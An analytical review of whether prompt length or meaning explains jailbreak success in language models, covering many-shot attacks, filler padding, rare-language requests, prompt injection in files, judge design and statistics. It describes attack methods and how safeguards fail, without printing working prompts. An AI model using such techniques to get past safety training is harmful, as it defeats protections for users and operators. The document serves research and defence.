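# Does Prompt Length Predict Jailbreak Success? Length and Meaning as Explanations of Long-Context Vulnerability

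## Long prompts, jailbreaks and the two explanations

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Many successful jailbreaks are long. Some wrap a request in pages of story, and others put hundreds of examples before it. Researchers disagree about why these prompts succeed. Some think the amount of text itself weakens the model's safeguards. Others think the meaning of the text weakens them, and that length matters only because a persuasive prompt needs room. The two explanations are easy to confuse because prompts with more persuasive material are nearly always longer.

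### Tokens and context windows

Language models read text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. Prompt length is the number of tokens in the prompt.

That number depends on the model as well as the text. Each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and tokenisers use many more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico gives the example of a Russian sentence asking for a train ticket to Tokyo, which is 28 tokens for GPT-4 and 14 for GPT-5. Any claim about prompt length is therefore relative to how a particular model splits the text.

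The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares it to working memory and counts the model's own answer as part of it. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's current flagship, of which the user's input may take up 922,000. Google's *Long context* equates one million tokens with eight English novels of average length, or about 125,000 tokens per novel. The typical window of early 2023 could not have held a novel or several hundred worked examples, so the question of how long prompts affect safety hardly arose.

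### Safety training and refusal

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developer then trains it on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions but declines harmful ones. Training a model to decline harmful instructions is called safety training. An answer that declines a request is a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines.

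Safety training covers only a sample of the inputs that a model can handle. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an older term, mismatched generalisation, for cases where a model understands an input that lies outside the range its safety training covered. Ciphers and rare languages are the usual examples, and very long prompts may be another. In *LongSafety*, a benchmark of tasks built on long documents, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier safety benchmarks mostly consist of single queries of a few hundred words at most. If developers used material of similar length for safety training, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would fall outside the range it covered, even where the model can read the prompt well.

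### The judge, and why refusal is only half the measurement

To test a jailbreak, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, and a judge decides whether each answer fulfils the request. The attack success rate is the share of requests judged to be fulfilled. The judge can be a person, but it is usually software when there are thousands of answers. Mu (2026) stresses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that different judges use different definitions of success.

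The simplest judges look for stock refusal phrases. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 listed phrases and does not open with an error or blocking message from the provider. Such a judge can mistake an answer that apologises in one of the listed phrases and then complies for a refusal, and can count an unusually worded refusal as a success.

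It also passes over a third possibility, that the model neither refuses nor manages the task. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built their judge around this point. A model gives useful help only when it is both willing and able to do so, and their scoring rule has a part for each:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and both ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

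Suppose a laboratory sends the same 100 harmful requests to a model in three different forms. The numbers are invented.

| Form of the prompt | Refused | Neither refused nor fulfilled | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Between A and B, the refusal rate drops from 95% to 20%, but the attack success rate stays at 4%. B and C have the same refusal rate but very different success rates. A keyword judge that detected refusals perfectly and counted every other response as a success would report 80% success for both. In B, the responses that neither refuse nor succeed might be vague or garbled, or might answer some other task. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes replies to rare-language requests that merely translate the request back into English.

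This confusion is likely with long prompts. Anthropic's documentation warns that a model's accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Extra length could therefore make a model both less likely to refuse and less able to help, and researchers who recorded only refusals would mistake form B for form C.

A rising refusal rate is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may refuse nearly all harmful requests in an unusual format because it refuses everything in that format. To control for this, they send harmless requests in the same format and take the difference between the two refusal rates. Studies of long prompts need the same control to show that a model recognises harm in them.

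The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any one of the permitted answers passes the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this chance rises from 1% for a single attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts. Comparing long prompts with short ones therefore means little unless both get the same number of attempts.

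### The length explanation and the semantic explanation

According to the length explanation, the number of tokens in a prompt affects how often attacks succeed, regardless of what the tokens mean. This explanation has a stronger and a weaker version, which require different evidence.

According to the strong form of the length explanation, adding enough text of any kind to a harmful request that the model normally refuses raises the success rate. Because this applies to every kind of text, finding one kind that leaves the success rate flat at every length would count against it.

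The weak form holds that length adds to the effect of hostile content, meaning content that already pulls the model towards compliance. A prompt that works one time in ten might work three times in ten after someone pads it out, while a plain request that the model reliably refuses would go on failing at any length. (Either form could also run in the opposite direction, with extra tokens lowering success, for instance because the model loses track of the task.)

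According to the semantic explanation, success depends on what the prompt conveys to the model, and length matters only because a longer prompt has room to convey more. If so, two prompts that convey the same thing should succeed equally often even if one is ten times as long, while prompts of equal length can have very different success rates if they convey different things.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) treats context length as a more important cause of jailbreak success than the number of examples in the prompt. Anthropic leans towards the explanation based on meaning in its account of many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on a large number of examples. In that account, the model picks up a pattern of behaviour from the examples through in-context learning, which happens within the prompt and needs no further training.

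Both explanations are harder to test than they sound. Adding tokens to a prompt always adds some content, so researchers cannot test length alone and have to approximate such a test by trying several kinds of added text. The semantic explanation is hard to test because almost any difference between two prompts can be called a difference in meaning after the fact. It is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which features of the text should matter.

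### What grows when a prompt grows

Four other quantities usually change along with the token count, and each could be the real cause of an effect that looks like length.

A longer prompt can contain more shots, which are example questions and answers that the attacker places before the real request. Typically, the assistant in the example complies. If every shot has about the same length, the number of shots and the number of tokens rise together, and no statistical method can tell their effects apart. To separate them, a researcher has to change the length of each shot or hold the total length fixed while changing the number of shots.

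Filler is text that lengthens a prompt without stating the harmful request or showing an example of compliance. Lu and colleagues compared instructions with no context, with randomly sampled words, with documents on an unrelated safety topic, and with documents on the topic of the instruction. The last three contexts were the same length, and all count as filler. Under the strong length explanation, they should have the same effect, whereas under the semantic explanation, the relevant documents could have an effect that random words lack.

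Filler placed after the request also moves the request further from the end of the prompt. Position affects performance on ordinary tasks, and Google advises users with a long context to put their question at the end. Lu and colleagues therefore ran every test case twice, once with the instruction before the context and once with it after, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe.

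The last quantity is the harmful share, h / (h + f), where h is the number of tokens in the harmful part of the prompt and f is the number in the rest. Dilution is the fall in this share as other text is added. If the harmful part stays the same length, doubling the length of the prompt halves the share, so an experiment that only adds filler cannot separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a smaller harmful share. To separate them, it would have to lengthen the harmful part as well.

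### Three cases

Three prompts illustrate what these definitions cover. The first is a short harmful request in a rare language. The second is the same request followed by the full text of a novel. The third is 250 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by the real request. Suppose the request takes 40 tokens and each example takes 200.

| Case | Length in tokens | Shots | Filler in tokens | Distance from request to end | Harmful share |
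|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-language request | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Request, then a novel | 125,040 | 0 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 0.03% |
| 250 examples, then the request | 50,040 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 100%, or 0.08% |

The last row has two entries because the harmful share depends on whether the examples count as harmful text. The whole prompt is harmful if they do, but less than one part in a thousand is harmful if only the final request counts. Researchers who report a harmful share have to decide which text they are counting.

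Neither form of the length explanation gives a reason to expect the rare-language request to succeed. The request may take twice as many tokens as it would in English, but 20 extra tokens are a negligible share of a million-token window. Success would not refute the length explanation, because its defenders claim only that length can cause success.

The semantic explanation is hard to apply to translated requests. A translation keeps the meaning, so if meaning is defined strictly, the request should get the same result as the English original. The explanation therefore needs a broader definition, in which meaning is what the model extracts from the text. That depends on how well the model processes the language and whether safety training covered it. Under this definition, the jailbreak can succeed, but it can also produce the outcome in form B of the invented table, where the model extracts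 too little to either refuse or help.

Adding the novel separates the positions more clearly. The strong length explanation predicts a clear rise in success. The weak form predicts a rise only if some requests in the rare language already succeeded without the novel. It predicts no change for the same request in plain English, which the model reliably refuses. On the semantic explanation, the novel should not help in either language because it has no bearing on the request. It might well reduce success, since after 125,000 tokens of fiction the model may respond as if its task were about the fiction. The judge would then record an answer that neither refuses nor fulfils the request.

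All the explanations predict that the prompt with 250 examples will succeed, so this case alone does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the prompt is changed. If the examples are replaced with 50,000 tokens from the novel, the strong form of the length explanation predicts about the same success as before, while the weak form and the semantic explanation predict that most of it disappears. If each example is cut from 200 tokens to 100 without changing what it demonstrates, both forms of the length explanation predict a fall in success, while the semantic explanation predicts little change. If neutral filler is inserted between the unchanged examples, the weak form predicts a rise and the semantic explanation does not. A study can therefore distinguish the explanations more reliably if it changes only one of these things at a time.

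### What a defender would do differently

A company that runs a language model can set a length rule, which caps prompts at some number of tokens or flags those above it. It can also use a meaning check, which passes the prompt or the answer to a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. Anthropic considered both approaches to many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. It noted that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but would take long inputs away from every user. The company also worked on classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model.

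If the strong length explanation is right, a length rule removes the cause, while a meaning check may work poorly. When a harmful request is followed by a novel, almost all of the text is harmless, and a classifier that is itself a language model may also be weakened by the extra tokens. If the semantic explanation is right, a length rule stops only the attacks that need a long prompt. It misses a harmful request in a rare language and any set of examples short enough to fit under the cap, and it blocks a lawyer's long contract. If the weak length explanation is right, it may make sense for the operator to accept long prompts but have the classifier examine them more closely than short ones.

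## Correlations between length and success in collected jailbreak prompts

The earliest evidence about length comes from prompts that people wrote and shared online. Researchers who collect such prompts can count the tokens, test the prompts on a model and check whether the longer ones succeed more often. Because the prompts are already written, researchers cannot vary length and content separately. Much of this work used models from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models.

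### Jailbreak prompts shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average of about 370 for regular prompts. The average length of jailbreaks also grew over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

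These figures compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether successful jailbreaks are longer than failed ones. The comparison is also hard to interpret. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to regular prompts for role-playing games and stories. Such prompts have to describe a character or a setting, which makes them longer whether or not the writer wants to get round a safeguard. It would be fairer to compare jailbreaks only with harmless role-play prompts.

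The growth over the year also has two possible explanations. Better safeguards may have forced users to write more text, or users may have combined more techniques in one prompt. The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording, and two of the largest groups support the second explanation. Prompts in the earliest group averaged 426 tokens, while those in a later group, which combined several techniques, averaged 934.

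Shen and colleagues also tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and 15 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. But adding a jailbreak prompt lowered the success rate for questions about political lobbying, which the models often answered without one.

Success rates also changed a great deal while length stayed the same. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the unchanged prompts fell below a 10% success rate. The researchers then reworded a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which should leave their length roughly the same, and success rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The new safeguard apparently depended on the wording of known prompts. Any correlation between length and success is therefore specific to the model and date tested.

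### The correlation coefficients

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) directly tested how length relates to success. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts from similar sources, combined them with harmful questions from a list of 161, and generated five answers to each combination, which human annotators scored. The questions averaged 8 to 17 tokens, depending on type, so nearly all the variation in length came from the jailbreak text around them.

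The researchers calculated three correlations between a prompt's length and its success rate on ChatGPT. Each runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.2074. Spearman's, which uses the ranks of lengths and success rates, was 0.2638. Kendall's, which compares prompts in pairs, was 0.1780, meaning that the longer prompt in a pair had the higher success rate about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. All three p-values were below 0.001, so correlations this large would rarely arise by chance if length and success were unrelated.

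The correlation is reliable but weak. Squaring Pearson's coefficient shows that a linear fit on length accounts for only about 4% of the variance in success rate (0.2074² ≈ 0.043). Predicting each prompt's success rate from its length would give errors only about 2% smaller than guessing the average every time. The slope is less negligible. Prompt lengths had a standard deviation of 317 tokens and success rates had one of about 0.4, so an extra 317 tokens went with an increase of roughly 8 percentage points in success rate.

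Yu and colleagues counted any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contained no useful information, which makes their result harder to use. Vague replies from a confused model would raise this measure, as with form B in the previous section. Their second measure partly addresses this. It gives a refusal 0 points, an uninformative answer 1, a general answer 2 and a detailed answer 3, then takes the best of the five answers to each question. Its correlation with length was 0.2180, almost the same as for the first measure. However, a shift from refusals to uninformative answers would raise the second measure too, so the similar correlation does not show that longer prompts produced more detailed help.

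Yu and colleagues dropped prompts with negative votes from forum users, which removed many likely failures. This could bias the correlation in either direction, depending on whether short or long failures attracted more negative votes. They also kept every variant of well-known prompts. These variants are similar in both length and success, so the 448 prompts provide less evidence than 448 independent prompts would, and the p-values are probably too small.

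Finally, the prompts averaged only 355 tokens, less than a tenth of even a typical context window in early 2023. A trend across a few hundred tokens gives no reason to expect the same trend across a few hundred thousand.

### How content can create a correlation with length

A confounder here is a third quantity that affects success and also tends to vary with length. It can produce a strong correlation between length and success even if length has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher collects 200 prompts, half of them plain requests and half role-play prompts.

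| Type of prompt | Number | Length in tokens | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | about 15 | 5 |
| Role-play | 100 | about 500 | 60 |

Within each type of prompt, lengths vary slightly and the longer prompts do no better than the shorter ones. The researcher pools all 200 prompts and finds a correlation of about 0.59 between length and success. Length seems to account for a third of the variance, almost eight times the share in the data of Yu and colleagues. Yet in this example, padding a plain request to 500 tokens would not make it more likely to succeed, and neither would adding text to a role-play prompt.

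The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. Suppose half of the role-play prompts have 300 tokens and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half have 700 tokens and succeed 50% of the time. Longer role-play prompts now succeed less often, and length makes no difference among the plain requests, but the correlation across all 200 prompts is still positive, at about 0.43.

A researcher can detect the problem only by looking at each type separately. Yu and colleagues sorted their prompts into five categories, and the category averages show a milder version of the same pattern.

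| Category | Prompts | Mean length in tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10 | 47 | 21% |
| Structured response | 42 | 156 | 20% |
| Role play | 141 | 305 | 24% |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | 397 | 29% |
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 434 | 27% |

The two categories with the longest prompts are also the two most successful. They differ from the other categories in what they ask the model to do, so either length or content could explain their success.

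But these categories cannot account for the whole correlation. If a prompt's category were the only link between its length and its success, the averages in the table would produce a correlation of only about 0.02, a tenth of the reported one. This calculation is rough because the averages cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, while the reported correlation covers only ChatGPT. Most of the correlation must therefore come from differences between prompts in the same category. Length itself could be the cause, or a finer difference in content could be. For example, the longer role-play prompts might give the model more instructions than the shorter ones.

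In one experiment from the same paper, the researchers altered the most effective prompt in their collection one part at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation. Removing either of two sets of instructions about the model's behaviour cut the success rate by almost half, while changing the characters' names made little difference. Replacing the instructions with a shorter version that conveyed the same meaning lowered the success rate less than removing them did, which favours the semantic explanation.

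The experiment covers a single prompt, and every deletion also made that prompt shorter. Yu and colleagues also concluded that repeating the important demands makes a prompt more effective. Repetition adds tokens without adding a new instruction, so the effect could come from length, but it could also come from emphasis, which is arguably part of what a text conveys. To tell which, a researcher would have to add the same number of neutral tokens instead, as in the controlled designs of a later section.

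### Two claims from 2025

Two later papers report a clearer relation between length and success, but they differ on its shape. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) tested more than 1,400 prompts on GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B. Success was highest, at 80.3%, for prompts of 101 to 150 tokens and dipped slightly for longer ones. Pathade suggests that the longer prompts were too wordy or that the models cut them off. Truncation is unlikely at this length, since even the context windows of early 2023 held far more.

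The evidence for a peak is weak. Pathade does not say how many prompts fell into each band, so the difference might come from a handful of cases. If the collection resembled that of Shen and colleagues, whose jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, the "above 150" band would include most of the prompts and a very wide range of lengths. Pathade's success rates for political, legal and explicit content are also 85.5%, 79.4% and 76.1%, the same three figures that Shen and colleagues had reported for similar topics on a different set of six models. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so it is unclear how much of the paper is new measurement.

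Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIANS OF THE AGENTIC SYSTEM*, claim a direct positive link between length and success on all five models they tested, among them Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured length in characters and plotted the relation, but the text gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of prompts, so readers cannot judge how strong or certain the link is. They attribute it less to length itself than to the room longer prompts leave for complicated commands, detailed context and several methods of deception, which is close to the semantic explanation. Their paper is also about many-shot attacks, in which a longer prompt normally contains more examples.

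Neither paper compares prompts that differ in length but have similar content. A peak at 101 to 150 tokens could appear because one effective kind of prompt happens to be about that long, and a steady rise could appear because attackers put their more elaborate ideas into longer prompts.

### Short prompts that succeed

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LATENTBREAK*, write that the relation between a jailbreak prompt's length and its success "remains largely unexplored". They introduce LatentBreak, an automated attack that adds few tokens to a harmful request, and compare it with several earlier attacks that add many more. They tested 159 harmful requests and reported how much each attack lengthened the requests on average. The table gives their results for two of the 13 models, before any filter blocks suspicious prompts.

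| Prompt | Vicuna-13B: added length | Vicuna-13B: success | Llama 3 8B: added length | Llama 3 8B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | none | 34.0% | none | 0.0% |
| LatentBreak | 6% | 74.8% | 24% | 28.3% |
| GCG | 106% | 89.9% | 127% | 1.9% |
| GBDA | 111% | 6.3% | 129% | 3.8% |
| SAA | 2,637% | 84.9% | 2,768% | 91.2% |
| AutoDAN | 4,679% | 89.3% | 5,082% | 0.6% |

The amount of text an attack adds does not predict how attacks rank by success on either Vicuna-13B or Llama 3 8B. On Vicuna-13B, GCG and GBDA both roughly double the length of the request, but GCG succeeds about 90% of the time and GBDA about 6%. AutoDAN makes the request almost 50 times as long and does no better than GCG. On Llama 3 8B, the longest prompts almost never work, while the second longest are by far the most effective.

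This comparison is more informative than a pooled correlation because every attack starts from the same requests, but it does not isolate length. The attacks also differ in content, in how they search for a prompt and in how many tries they make. LatentBreak, for instance, checks for success after each of up to 30 rounds. The results do show that a long prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for success on these models. They are still consistent with the weak length explanation, since extra tokens might strengthen a prompt whose content already works. These prompts are also short, like those from online forums. A 20-token request would grow to only about 1,000 tokens in the longest case.

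### Long prompts with more reasoning

Researchers sometimes describe successful prompts by length and content together. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues evaluated small open models and several defences that need no retraining, and concluded that "long, reasoning-heavy prompts" consistently get past the defences. These prompts differ from simple attacks in both length and reasoning, so this finding alone does not show which of the two matters.

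The researchers propose four reasons why long prompts should work. One is that a long text spreads the model's attention more thinly, which would be an effect of length. The other three depend on what the text says: the model tends to stay consistent with its context, the prompt escalates gradually, and harmless material hides the harmful instruction.

The attack results do not separate these reasons. Jaiswal and colleagues sent the same 73 jailbreak prompts to six models and reported the outcomes by model and by source. Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 49 prompts, Llama 3.2 3B to 36 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to only one. Length cannot explain these differences, since every model received the same prompts. Prompts from the most effective source succeeded 50% of the time, while those from one Reddit forum never did. The differences between sources could come from length, content or age, and the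 researchers note that some popular Reddit jailbreaks are outdated.

Missing answers also complicate the comparison. Gemma 3 1B timed out on 20 of the 73 prompts, so its attack success rate is 67% of all prompts but 92% of those it completed. Qwen 3 4B completed none, so its safety can't be judged from its score of zero harmful answers. The researchers had already left four models out of this test because some of them often stalled on complex, long prompts. If the remaining models also timed out more often on long prompts, counting timeouts as failed attacks would make length look less effective than it is. Excluding timeouts would leave only the long prompts that the models could handle.

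The tests with defences used a different set of 74 prompts, which the researchers describe as more advanced, more structured and richer in context. The researchers therefore changed the prompts and added the defences at the same time. To test whether length helps prompts get past a defence, they would have needed long prompts without elaborate reasoning and short prompts with it.

### Predicting success from the model's internal state

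In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model instead of measuring the text. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, to predict before the model wrote any answer whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods on five open models. An automated judge counted an attempt as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request, excluding vague or incoherent answers, which is a stricter standard than that of Yu and colleagues.

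The researchers balanced the data so that half of the attempts were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On attack methods seen in training, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Internal state thus appears to predict success far better than prompt length, which had a correlation of 0.2 with success, although the two results come from different models and measures.

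The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues trained them on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The highest averages were for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, but add that there might still be a universal feature that their probes could not detect.

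If length affected success in the same way under every attack, a probe trained on some methods could in principle use that relation to predict success on another. The poor transfer is therefore evidence against a single length signal that predicts success everywhere, but it is weak evidence. The probes are given only the state at the last token of the prompt, and that state may not encode length in a form they can use.

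The main text of the paper describes no control for length, and this affects the good results on familiar attacks too. Attack methods differ greatly in success. On Ministral 8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe could do well just by recognising the method, and if the methods add different amounts of text, length could help it do so. A classifier given only the token count would be a useful baseline. If it did almost as well as the probes, their accuracy would be little evidence that they respond to meaning.

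Kirch and colleagues also ran an experiment with prompt length held fixed. They took 100 plain harmful requests and altered each model's internal state while it processed them and wrote its answers, pushing the state towards what a probe associated with jailbreak success or failure. Without any alteration, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Steering with the most effective type of probe raised this to 41.0% in one direction and lowered it to 4.8% in the other. The requests had the same tokens each time, so a change in the internal state is enough to change compliance without any added text. Added length alone might still produce such a change.

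## What a zero correlation shows and does not show

In collected jailbreak prompts, the correlation between length and success is weak but positive. A correlation of zero would show that length has no effect only if certain assumptions about the sample, the measurements and the mix of prompts were true. If one of them is false, length can have a large effect even when the correlation is correctly calculated as zero.

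As of October 2026, no study of long-context jailbreaks appears to have published a correlation near zero. The closest result comes from attacks on models that check code for security flaws. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found a Pearson correlation of −0.122 between code length and attack success on GPT-4o. They cautioned that the relation is not purely linear and that ceiling effects partly weaken the correlations for some other models.

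The lack of published null results is only weak evidence that length matters. Mura and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not account for how many tokens an attack uses, so few researchers have had a reason to calculate the correlation. Those who did and found no correlation may have left the result out of their papers.

*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) concludes from only 15 files that file length is unlikely to be a major driver of attack success. The paper is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The researchers compared the length of each file, taken from code repositories, with the success rate of attacks hidden in it, using GPT-5.4. Spearman's coefficient was −0.34, with a p-value of 0.22.

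### The premises of the inference

To get from "length and success are uncorrelated" to "length has no effect", a researcher needs six premises:

1. The correlation is close to zero among all prompts of the kind studied, and not just in the sample.
2. The measure of success would register an effect if there were one.
3. A correlation coefficient would detect the effect whatever its shape.
4. The prompts cover the lengths that the conclusion is about.
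5. If the correlation is zero across all the prompts, it is also zero for each model and each kind of prompt.
6. Nothing else that changes with length offsets its effect.

### Precision

A sample correlation differs from the true one by chance, and the usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval. Correlations cannot go beyond −1 or 1, which makes their sampling errors lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by converting the correlation r to another scale:

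z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the Fisher z scale, sampling errors are roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent prompts. The researcher calculates the 95% confidence interval as z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), then converts both ends back to correlations.

Jaiswal and colleagues did not report a correlation with prompt length. If they had found a correlation of exactly zero across their 73 jailbreak prompts, the standard error would be 1/√70, or about 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.23 to 0.23. That interval includes the correlation of 0.2074 that Yu and colleagues found, so the two studies would not contradict each other. The interval would be wider for Llama 3.2 1B, which completed only 42 of the 73 prompts because of timeouts.

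| Independent prompts or files | Observed correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.34 | −0.73 to 0.21 |
| 42 | 0 | −0.30 to 0.30 |
| 73 | 0 | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| 385 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The first row uses the figures from *Where You Inject Matters*. The formula is only approximate for Spearman's coefficient. The results from the 15 files are compatible with both a strong tendency for attacks to fail more often with longer files and a modest tendency for them to succeed more often, so 15 files are too few to show that length is unimportant.

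Readers often have to calculate such intervals themselves. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed papers that measure attack success rates and found that only about 5% included statistical tests of how those rates vary.

### Equivalence testing

A high p-value means that the data are compatible with a correlation of zero, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To show that a correlation is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 0.1 in either direction, within which any correlation would be too small to matter. The test must then reject both the hypothesis that the true correlation is 0.1 or more and the hypothesis that it is −0.1 or less. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval, which uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of the 1.96 used for a 95%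 interval, lies inside the margin.

With 200 prompts and a correlation of 0.03, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.15. The correlation is not significantly different from zero, but the interval is too wide to conclude that it is negligible. With 10,000 prompts and the same correlation, the researcher could conclude that the correlation is significantly different from zero but too small to matter.

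If the observed correlation is exactly zero, a 95% interval from about 385 independent prompts excludes correlations stronger than 0.1 in either direction. But samples rarely give exactly zero, so even if the true correlation is zero, a study with 385 prompts has only about a one in four chance of passing the equivalence test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 850 prompts.

A margin of 0.1 also allows a larger effect than it might seem. Suppose half of all prompts succeed, and their lengths are spread evenly from almost nothing to the full context window. A correlation of 0.1 then corresponds to a success rate about 17 percentage points higher for the longest prompts than for the shortest. Many companies would care about that difference, so it makes more sense to set the margin in percentage points.

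### Prompts that are not independent

All these figures assume independent prompts, but forum collections contain many variants of well-known jailbreaks, which are not independent. If 400 prompts consist of 40 families of ten near-identical variants, they provide about as much information as 40 independent prompts. The interval around zero is then about ±0.31 instead of ±0.10.

Experiments that send one request at many lengths have a related problem. Comparing a request with itself is a good idea, because it removes the differences between requests. But requests can respond differently to length, and testing more lengths does not reveal how other requests would respond. Suppose a researcher sends 20 requests at 20 lengths each, which makes 400 prompts. Suppose also that the effect of going from the shortest to the longest prompt varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 percentage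 points. The standard error of the average effect is then at least 30/√20, or 6.7 points, however many lengths the researcher adds. The 95% interval is about ±14 points. For generalising to other requests, the effective sample is closer to 20 than to 400. (If every request responded in the same way, reusing them would cost nothing.)

*Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, an Aithos Foundation study, is an extreme case of many measurements of a single scenario. It puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information, using 200 rewordings of different lengths, each run 100 times per model. The resulting 20,000 answers per model give very precise violation rates for each wording, but only for that scenario. The study also tests misconduct under pressure rather than jailbreaks.

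### Floors, ceilings and the judge

A correlation can be computed only if both quantities vary. In the Aithos experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 did not assist with insider trading at any length, so the correlation between length and violations is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the violation rate, which is zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), which is not about length, tested 30 prompts on Llama 2 7B and likewise could not compute correlations for the types of attack that never succeeded.

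When only a few attacks succeed, the correlation can be calculated, but it depends on how long those few prompts happen to be. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave a harmful answer to one of the 73 prompts from Jaiswal and colleagues. If that prompt were of average length, the correlation would be exactly zero. If it were two standard deviations longer than average, the correlation would be 0.24. Ceilings cause the same problem, because a model that fulfils nearly every request at 100 tokens can hardly get worse at 100,000.

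The choice of judge can also create a floor or a ceiling. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in rare languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, but 2.7% of the time according to a stricter judge that followed the StrongREJECT scoring rule. Adding text to these attacks could show almost no effect of length with either judge, because the keyword judge's rate has little room to rise and the stricter judge's rate has little room to fall.

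Random errors by the judge also shrink the measured effect. If the judge mislabels 20% of successes and 20% of failures, a true rise in success from 20% to 60% appears as a rise from 32% to 56%. With a small sample, the researcher could easily miss the smaller rise.

### Effects that rise and fall

Suppose a researcher tests equal numbers of short, medium and long prompts, with evenly spaced lengths, and the prompts succeed 20%, 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. Success varies with length, but Pearson's coefficient is exactly zero because the rise and the fall cancel. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are zero too, because they also measure whether success tends to move in one direction as length increases.

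Comparing the three groups directly would reveal the effect. The length group accounts for 16% of the variance in success, about four times the share that a linear fit explained in Yu and colleagues' data. With 100 prompts in each group, a chi-squared test for any difference between the groups would give a p-value below one in a billion. Researchers should therefore plot success against length before interpreting a correlation.

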